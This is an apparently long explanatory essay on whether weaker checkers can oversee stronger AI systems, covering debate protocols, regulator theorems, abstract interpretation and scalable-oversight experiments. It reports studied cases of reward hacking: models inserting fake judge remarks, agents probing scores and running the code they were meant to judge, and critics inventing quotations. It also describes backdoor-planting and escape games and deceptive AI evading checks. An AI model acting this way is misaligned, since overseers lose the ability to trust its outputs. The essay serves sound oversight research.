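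Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from the false argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits what she can gain on average from wrong answers. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If her argument is not stable, she may lose even though she is right.

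The guarantee for Bob has two practical weaknesses. The bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, and includes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to rely on training to find a good enough Bob. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

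### What one hidden flaw costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice says most of the 99 papers on some question support her claim. If she says 66 do and she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says only 50 support her, a single false case would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a one in fifty chance of finding it.

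Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses at once if her argument depends too much on individual subclaims. They measure this dependence by a number ρ, which is 4 for a two-thirds majority. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would give him a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Checking every paper at every level would take almost 10 billion checks.

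This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. For an argument that needs every subclaim to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims, and random sampling barely reduces the amount of checking.

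"B never reveals the password" is a claim of this kind. If A can learn about B only by testing one input at a time, the claim consists of one subclaim for each possible input, and all of them must be true. The opposite claim, that B sometimes reveals the password, is much easier to establish because it has a short certificate, an input on which B reveals it. A can check the certificate by running B once.

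To confirm that B never does it, A would need an argument that covers many inputs at once. Developers can sometimes design a system so that such an argument is possible, as with the program whose last step doubles a whole number. Nobody has found a comparable argument for the objective of a large trained network.

A could still learn something by asking a strong critic to look for an input on which B misbehaves. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a hidden flaw, and the critic would find it four times out of five. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2 per cent. If the critic would find the flaw only one time in twenty, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent. A therefore needs to know how good the critic is and whether it would report what it found. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about debate, which assumes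 that the two systems have equal abilities and a proper incentive to argue against each other, and that at least one of them is truthful.

Debate also needs a clear claim. Human judgement can replace an exact definition of "safe" only if the debaters can reduce the question to points that people judge reliably. The theorem about prover-estimator debate also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim, but B may be no better than A at predicting what its own weights would make it do in a new situation.

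### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Some AI researchers think these ideas could help people supervise AI systems that do research on AI safety. Jan Leike, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that people could have AI systems produce the research and concentrate on evaluating it. In his view, this requires only a system good enough to help find a way to make AI safe, not a complete solution to that problem.

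Leike points out that evaluation is easier than generation in many parts of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they could never play in, and customers can compare phones that they could never build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, but its reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. In an experiment, two committees judging the same papers agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

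Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Work designed to mislead is also harder to evaluate. For example, an AI that secretly controlled the random numbers used in training could plant a hidden flaw in another system, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code isn't safe to run before it is reviewed, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw in it.

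AI systems might help with some of these cases. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that confirming a bug another model has pointed out is much easier than finding it yourself. Debate relies on this asymmetry, and researchers have tested it in experiments with people and language models.

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that the comparison with P and NP proves much less than people think. Problems in NP are by definition ones whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't surprising that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He gives an example where checking is harder: it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

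One reply is that we don't need to judge arbitrary programs. If we can't tell whether a program halts, we can ask for a simpler one, much as a type checker rejects some good programs it can't verify. Wentworth answers that this is risky when the other side wants to deceive us, because it will look for programs that seem simple to us but aren't. Checking is also hard when a claim has to hold for every possible input. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel qualified to review papers if missing a mistake meant death.

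His critics reply that delegating work to AI requires only a reasonable chance of catching a cheat. A security hole may be hard to find, but once someone has pointed it out, it is usually easy to confirm, if only by using it to break into the system. Wentworth doubts that this always holds, because juries often reach unreliable verdicts even though opposing lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. He adds that cases in which people can't recognise a flaw would be hard to notice, so knowing of few such cases tells us little.

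The disagreement is partly about how much harm a single mistake would do. If A checks a long series of small tasks by B, catching one cheat in ten could be enough to discourage cheating or reveal it early. But if A has to decide once whether B may run without supervision, one missed flaw could matter more than all the successful checks. Catching many flaws then does not help much unless A has good reason to believe it would have caught the important one.

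### Work that is hard to evaluate

Some kinds of work are also easier to check than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research in his essay series "How do we solve the alignment problem?"

- In what he calls "number go up" research, a single measurement shows whether the work has improved, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text.
- In normal science, researchers have to interpret results and judge which experiments are worth doing, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith puts much of AI safety research here.
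- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can mostly only think and argue about whether a conclusion is right. They don't get to see the answer afterwards.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science because they can run experiments and use formal methods such as mathematical proof. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker, and disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries. Breaking a question into parts and listening to debates may not be enough. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new work in string theory, even with both methods. He suggests that human experts might be in the same position with work by much stronger AI systems.

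Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic about getting AI systems to do safety research at the level of the best human experts. The systems could start with experimental work, which people can evaluate comparatively well, and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. This would take a great deal of research, and he thinks it could fail for lack of time or money even if the approach is sound.

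A can test whether B refuses a certain request, but it also has to judge whether the tests together support a conclusion about situations they did not cover. Carlsmith regards that kind of overall argument as partly conceptual. He therefore suggests examining the process that produced a system's work as well as the work itself, including how the system was trained, how its behaviour carries over to new situations and what researchers can see inside it. If A had good evidence that B was honestly trying to do what its developers asked, it would not need to check every result so closely. But if B were deceptive, it could behave well wherever it expected A to look.

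## The view that knowing the objective is enough

Carlsmith suggested that A could check B's work less closely if A had good evidence of what B was trying to do. A stronger version of this idea is that A could trust B while understanding very little else about it. Knowing a system's aim can let us predict where it will end up even when nobody can predict how it will get there.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

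In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict Kasparov's moves. He could only guess the best move in each position, and he would make the same guesses for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore raises the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won, without changing his forecast of any single move. He can't say which of these many positions will come up, but a win for Mr. G would count against his belief.

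His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. If there are 20 junctions on the way, with three possible directions at each, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, and he has no idea which one the driver will take. Yet he can be confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had set off from another part of the city. This differs from an ordinary shortcut for predicting an outcome. If a coin starts on heads and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes. The rule that gives this answer also gives the answer for every earlier minute, whereas he can predict where the drive will end but not the turns along the way.

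This argument is strong when applied to A and B. Most of the difficulties so far get worse as B becomes more capable, but here B's ability helps. The better Kasparov plays, the safer it is to bet on him. If A knew that B steers towards what its developers asked for, B's extra ability would be a reason to expect good results. A might also be able to write down B's objective in a few sentences, although a complete description of B takes two terabytes.

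According to Yudkowsky, the passenger has to know that the driver wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. If the driver secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the driver's skill and knowledge of the city would make him more likely to miss it.

One reader of the essay objected that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without calculating its path, yet gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball will go, whereas the odds a weak player assigns to each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict who will win. A third saw nothing strange in predicting a result without predicting the actions that produce it. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C, though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in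 the room. He added that we can recognise such a system from outside because the result stays the same while the actions vary. A could look for the same pattern in B.

Knowing what result B wants doesn't tell A what else B will do while pursuing it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't foresee a strong chess program's moves but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. The novice knows this because the program can only make chess moves, not because it wants to win. An agent that wanted only to win, and that had hands, might well knock over the board if it were losing. The airport passenger also relies on his friend's separate aim of not running anyone over. B can write and run code, so A needs to know what B will avoid as well as what it is trying to achieve.

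### A regulator and what it regulates

A well-known theorem seems to rule out trust based only on knowing the objective. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that regulating anything requires making a model of it. The title suggests that if A's job is to keep B's behaviour within bounds, A must contain a model of B, and readers often take this to mean a complete model.

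The theorem itself is much narrower. Suppose a regulator controls the heating in a house. The outcome is the room temperature, which depends on the weather and the heater's setting.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C |
| Mild | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| Warm | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out they are and is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from the system's events to the regulator's, so it always responds to the same event in the same way. Here h sends cold to high, mild to low and warm to off, and the room is always at 20°C.

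The proof shows that an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same event. Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely, and in cold weather the regulator chooses low half the time. The room is then at 20°C five times in six and at 15°C one time in six, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator chose high more often in cold weather, 20°C would become even more common. Making the more common outcome more common always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If two settings gave the same temperature, an optimal regulator could use both, but the simplest one would use only one. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, and call those unnecessarily complex.

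The mapping can leave out nearly everything about the system. A cold foggy morning and a cold clear one both map to the high setting, so the regulator needn't distinguish them. If a house were so well insulated that the weather made no difference, h would map every event to the same setting, and this would still be a model under the theorem. If A can only let B run or stop it, its mapping divides everything B might do into two classes.

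In his essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the 1970 title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He notes that a regulator that just copies the system's state would count as a model of it. He also points out that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that gets information about whatever disturbs the system, but their proof tacitly assumes it can respond directly to the system's state. For A, this would mean seeing what B is about to do, and what would follow, before it happens. So the theorem shows neither that A needs a complete model of B nor that A can get by with a small one.

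The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it depends only on how constant the outcomes are, whether or not anyone wanted them. A heater that kept the room at exactly 40°C in all weathers would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

Wentworth then works out when a regulator really does have to store a model. Suppose someone hears a detailed weather forecast in the morning and learns only in the afternoon what she will be doing. If she always goes to a museum, she can forget the forecast. If she might sail, hike or dry hay, she has to remember whatever could matter for any of these. Wentworth proves that a regulator must store the equivalent of full probabilities for every possible state of the system, given what it has learned, under four conditions:

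- It makes the best possible decisions.
- It gets some information early and has to keep it for later.
- It keeps as little as it can.
- What it learns later can present it with so many different problems that any difference in those probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them.

If A has only one question to answer about B, it doesn't meet the last condition, because it can forget anything irrelevant to that question. A general assistant such as B comes closer to meeting the condition, since people may ask it almost anything about the world.

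### Signs without numbers

Merging the cells of an automaton is one way to discard detail. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a more systematic method that programmers use. A computer works through a program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For each operation, a rule gives a description of the result that holds for all values the input descriptions allow.

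Jeon (2025), in the lecture *Static Analysis Example 1 (Sign Domain)*, uses the sum 30 × 12 + 11 × 9. If we track only whether numbers are even or odd, this becomes even × even + odd × odd. The first product is even and the second is odd, so their sum, 459, must be odd. The same is true of every other sum of this form.

The same method can prove that a program never returns a negative number. This one adds up the squares of a list of whole numbers:

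```
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    total = total + n * n
return total
```

We keep track only of whether each value is negative or not.

1. At the start, total is 0, which is not negative.
2. We know nothing about n, so we consider both cases. A negative number times a negative number is positive, and if n is not negative, its square isn't either. So n * n is never negative.
3. Adding two numbers that aren't negative gives another. So if total isn't negative before a pass through the loop, it isn't negative afterwards.
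4. Therefore total is never negative, however many passes there are.

This covers every possible list, and we never had to add anything up. The method can even answer some questions about the Collatz program. Halving a positive even number gives a positive number, and so does tripling a positive number and adding 1. So a run that starts from a positive number never reaches a negative one, although nobody knows whether every such run stops.

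The rules have to be correct for the actual program. Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, traces the rule of signs back to the seventh-century Indian mathematician Brahmagupta, who treated zero as a separate case. An early computer version by Michel Sintzoff counted zero as positive, so it made 0 × −1 negative. Cousot also gives an example from the programming language Java, whose standard absolute-value method returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The rule of signs implies that the result is never negative, but Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart and the method returns it unchanged.

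An abstraction can also leave out details needed to answer a question. Suppose that a shop's program calculates `price - discount`, where both are positive and the discount is always half the price. The result is always positive, but an analysis that tracks only signs will return "unknown", because subtracting one positive number from another can give a result of either sign. Tracking the range of each value is more precise but still not enough. If prices run from 10 to 100 and discounts from 5 to 50, the ranges allow any difference from −40 to 95, because they don't record how the discount depends on the price. If the analysis also records that the discount is never more than the price, it can show that the result is never negative.

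Miné's thesis, *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, develops abstractions that keep some of these connections. They became part of the analyser Astrée and helped prove that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and A380 has no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Urban's *Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes the method as sound by construction but generally not complete, so it can raise false alarms about correct programs.

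With this method, a checker can therefore be certain about one semantic property of a program while ignoring almost everything else about it. The method is much harder to apply to B. If we add a thousand numbers and know only that each lies between −0.1 and 0.1, we can conclude only that the total lies between −100 and 100. A large network does such sums repeatedly, so simple ranges can soon become too wide to be useful. A also lacks an exact statement of the right objective to replace "never negative".

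### Does B have an objective of its own?

The argument from aims depends on four assumptions about B.

- B has an objective that we can describe separately from everything else it knows and can do.
- The objective governs what B does in situations unlike those A has seen.
- The objective stays the same as B learns.
- A can state the objective in terms that match B's concepts.

Kasparov playing chess meets all of these conditions. The rules define a win in every game he could play, studying new openings doesn't change his goal of winning, and he and his spectators agree on what checkmate is.

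In a traditional chess program, one routine scores positions and another searches for moves that lead to high scores. A programmer could reverse the scores, and the same program would try to lose. Nobody wrote a scoring routine into B. When B refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may depend on what it knows about chemistry, how it reads the request, and many examples of how careful people answer. B may have no set of weights that holds only the aim behind this refusal, and in that case nobody could read its objective without understanding much of B.

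However, the airport passenger doesn't need to find his friend's wish in any particular part of the friend's brain. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) similarly let an observer define a goal by picking a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its surroundings stay in that set forever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though these beliefs may be trivial. Another observer might choose a different good set, but the patterns that make an interpretation work are real features of the system.

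If we think of objectives in this way, B can have one even if it is spread through all of B's weights. Wentworth also gives a reason to expect B to have one. He compares his result to an argument that a trained system with too little room to store a response to every situation may end up searching for ways to reach an internal goal. But that argument doesn't tell us which goal the system will have, so A would still have to infer B's objective from B's behaviour.

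### Two aims with the same record

More than one objective can fit the same behaviour. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps its own sensor at 20°C. Nobody can tell these two objectives apart until someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor. The heating then stays off and the room gets cold.

B could be aiming to do what its developers asked for or to produce whatever A approves of. If A starts out thinking these aims equally likely, and B's behaviour in 10,000 tests fits both, A should still think them equally likely afterwards. A could learn which aim B has only from a case in which A approves the wrong thing. It can't recognise such a case by itself, because it would have to know that its own judgement was mistaken. The developers could create such cases by giving B tasks whose correct answers they know and A doesn't. This works only if B can't tell these tasks from ordinary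 ones and the tasks resemble the situations that matter later.

### What learning can change

B's behaviour may change while its objective stays the same. A driver who hears about roadworks takes different turns but still goes to the airport. If B's weights stay fixed and B only takes in new information, A could hope that B's behaviour will change only in this way, with its objective intact. Even then, the same objective can lead to very different behaviour. An assistant that aims to keep customers satisfied may learn that a customer prefers flattery to correct advice, and start flattering them.

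Further training is riskier because it changes the weights. If the same weights hold both B's knowledge and its aims, training that adds knowledge may also change the aims. Demski and colleagues' theorem about agents with no reason to modify themselves doesn't help here, because it concerns changes an agent chooses, and developers choose how to train B. They can freeze a version that A has approved, but every improved version needs a new judgement.

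### A's concepts and B's

Even if the objective is clear and stable, A has to state it in its own concepts, which may not match B's. In the sign and parity examples, A wants to know whether a number is negative, but B records only whether it is even or odd. A can't tell from B's records, because both even and odd numbers can be negative. B's concepts would be enough if they were finer than A's. If B recorded the exact number, A's "negative" would correspond to a definite group of B's cases.

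A more capable system will often have finer concepts, which is the best reason for optimism here. But a better understanding of the world doesn't always include the old concepts. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, dropped the assumption that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, because the answer depends on how the observer is moving. If two events 300 million kilometres apart are simultaneous for us, they are about a tenth of a second apart for an observer moving along the line between them at 30 kilometres a second, and almost ten minutes apart for one moving at half the speed of light. An instruction to do two things "at the same time" is clear enough in ordinary life, but a physicist working with a fast spacecraft would have to ask what it meant.

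The same could happen to an objective such as "do what the customer wants". Suppose B can predict that a customer will accept an offer if B describes it one way and reject it if B describes it another way. A can usually ignore this, because it can't predict the customer's answers well enough for the difference to matter. For B, "what the customer wants" depends on what B decides to say, and there may be several ways to make the phrase precise. These definitions would agree on most of the cases A has seen, and A may never have considered the cases where they differ.

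Under Wentworth's theorem, even a regulator that has to store a full model of the system can encode it in any way that preserves the information. So even if B does have a counterpart to A's concept of harm, A can't assume that B stores it in a form A recognises. Auditors who look for objectives inside trained models face the same problem.

A could restrict itself to claims that mean the same to both systems. "Never output this exact password" is one, because it refers only to a string of characters. But that rule still allows B to leak the password letter by letter. "Never help anyone to find out the password" covers this case, but then A has to know what B counts as helping. A could also ask B which of its concepts come closest to "help" and "harm", but the answer would be useful only if A already had reason to think B was honest.

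## Do weaker checkers keep up with stronger models?

If A can't trust what B says about its goals, A has to find B's faults some other way. Researchers have begun to measure how well weaker checkers do this. Nobody has a superhuman system to experiment on, so a small model or a person without expertise stands in for A, and a stronger model stands in for B. The researchers choose questions whose answers they know but the checker may not, then count the checker's mistakes.

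### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early three-step experiment at OpenAI in which a weaker model taught a stronger one instead of judging it.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

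The student in step 2 might copy its teacher, including its mistakes, or it might draw on what it already knew and give the right answer. A faces the same uncertainty about B's objective, but here the researchers had the correct answers and could tell which had happened.

The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and a copy of the student trained on correct answers scores 90, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computation as that of the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of the much older GPT-2. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers raised this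 to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their test may have been too easy. A future system may know a great deal about how people judge things, so it would be easier for it to copy its supervisors' mistakes than it was for GPT-4 to copy a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

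Wen, Qiu and colleagues later tried the same problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a teacher of half a billion weights and a student of four billion. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

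That figure probably overstates the method's performance, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of the gain may come from picking lucky runs. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. When the team adapted another of the agents' leading methods to Anthropic's own training data and Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

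The researchers also checked the agents' work. Some agents worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the test. Still, Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves.

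A weak teacher may be a smaller problem than an unfamiliar domain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains strong models on weak labels in four different ways and tests them in a new domain. They scored 5.45 to 8.05 points below a model trained on correct answers from the new domain. But a model trained on correct answers from the old domain also scored 5.22 points below it, so the weak labels account for only 0.23 to 2.83 points of the gap.

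### Judging an argument

In the experiments closest to A's task, the weaker party gives a verdict. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people consulting an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did unaided.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as both debaters and judges. Copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges that were equally strong or weaker, such as GPT-3.5. The nine tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and every question had two possible answers. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy was a weak baseline, since the consultant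 had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate was clearly more accurate than a judge answering without help only when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

The 2024 study also let consultants choose which answer to defend. Judges believed them as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

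*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap in ability by how many problems each model could solve alone. The last column shows how much the critic raised the judge's score. The score counts success on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

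| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

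The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The second and third rows show no reliable effect.

The gap in solving ability doesn't predict these results. Debate helped when the gap was about 8 points and when it was 50, but not when it was 9 or 13. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. By contrast, without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost nothing.

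Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Their critic was also free to agree with a correct answer, and nobody had trained it to mislead the judge. If A used a copy of B to criticise B, A couldn't assume the same of that copy.

Some judges may do better when the stronger systems work out their disagreements instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models do this step by step before a judge decides. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The two models could also agree on something false, and the judge would then hear no objection.

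The largest recent test with people is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In five experiments, 507 participants without expertise in the subjects judged pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and fell slightly after a consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. If debate had no effect, a change as large as the one after debate would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote gave 65.3 per cent accuracy.

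These figures are encouraging for debate but a long way from what A needs, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Language models were less consistent judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be chance. Larger panels of models weren't significantly more accurate. When similar judges on a panel discussed their verdicts, those in a correct minority changed their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority. With a more varied panel, those in a mistaken minority changed theirs more often.

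Carro and colleagues chose model judges that scored below the debaters on public benchmarks, but those scores measure the gap in ability only roughly. For human judges, they relied on the participants' lack of expertise.

### Training against the checker

None of the debaters so far had been trained on its judge's verdicts. Training reinforces whatever a checker approves, so it could teach a model what the checker misses.

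Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, rewarding it when a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The stronger model started slightly below that rate but soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, never for training.

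Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge. It did this about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost always later. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

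Debate worked only with restrictions. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. The team therefore limited critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues now think a model trained by debate will learn to exploit its judge unless something limits the debaters.

They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy nearly returned to the level reached with the normal judge. In a separate test, a critic that learned from correct answers became good at recognising mistakes, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of them. A's critic could therefore know what is wrong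 with B and still fail to persuade A.

The whole study used one pair of models, and every problem had a definite answer.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play four games to test how a checker's success changes with the gap in ability between it and the model it checks. In each game, the checker, called the "Guard", tries to catch or stop the other model, called "Houdini".

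They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the chance that the Guard wins is 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance.

1. In each game, the models played one another in both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.
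2. From these results, they worked out two ratings per model for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.
3. They compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. This served as a measure of general ability.
4. They fitted lines showing how much a Guard or a Houdini gains in the game from being more able in general.

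These lines gave estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success | Which role gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Choose between two answers that models argue for | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that the Houdini put in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
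| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would score 50 per cent. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, except in debate, where the rate levels off at about 50 per cent.

In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs with backdoors worked as intended. When a backdoor did work, stronger Houdinis were no better at hiding it. In Wargames, stronger Houdinis did no better than weak ones, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies.

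These estimates need caution because they depend on extending the fitted lines. The models' ratings on Chatbot Arena ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Those ratings come from people's votes, which are an imperfect measure of ability. The Houdinis were also following instructions to misbehave and had no training in how to do it well.

### Chains of checkers

If the gap between A and B is too large for A to check B directly, a series of smaller steps might work. A would check a slightly stronger system, which would check a stronger one, and so on up to B. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

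If each link in a chain succeeds with probability p, and all n links have to succeed, the chain succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per link | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% |

For all ten links to succeed 99 per cent of the time, p has to be at least 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999, so each checker can fail only about once in a thousand times. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, since a checker that failed once in a thousand times would pass that many about 5 per cent of the time. None of the experiments above comes close to a 99.9 per cent success rate.

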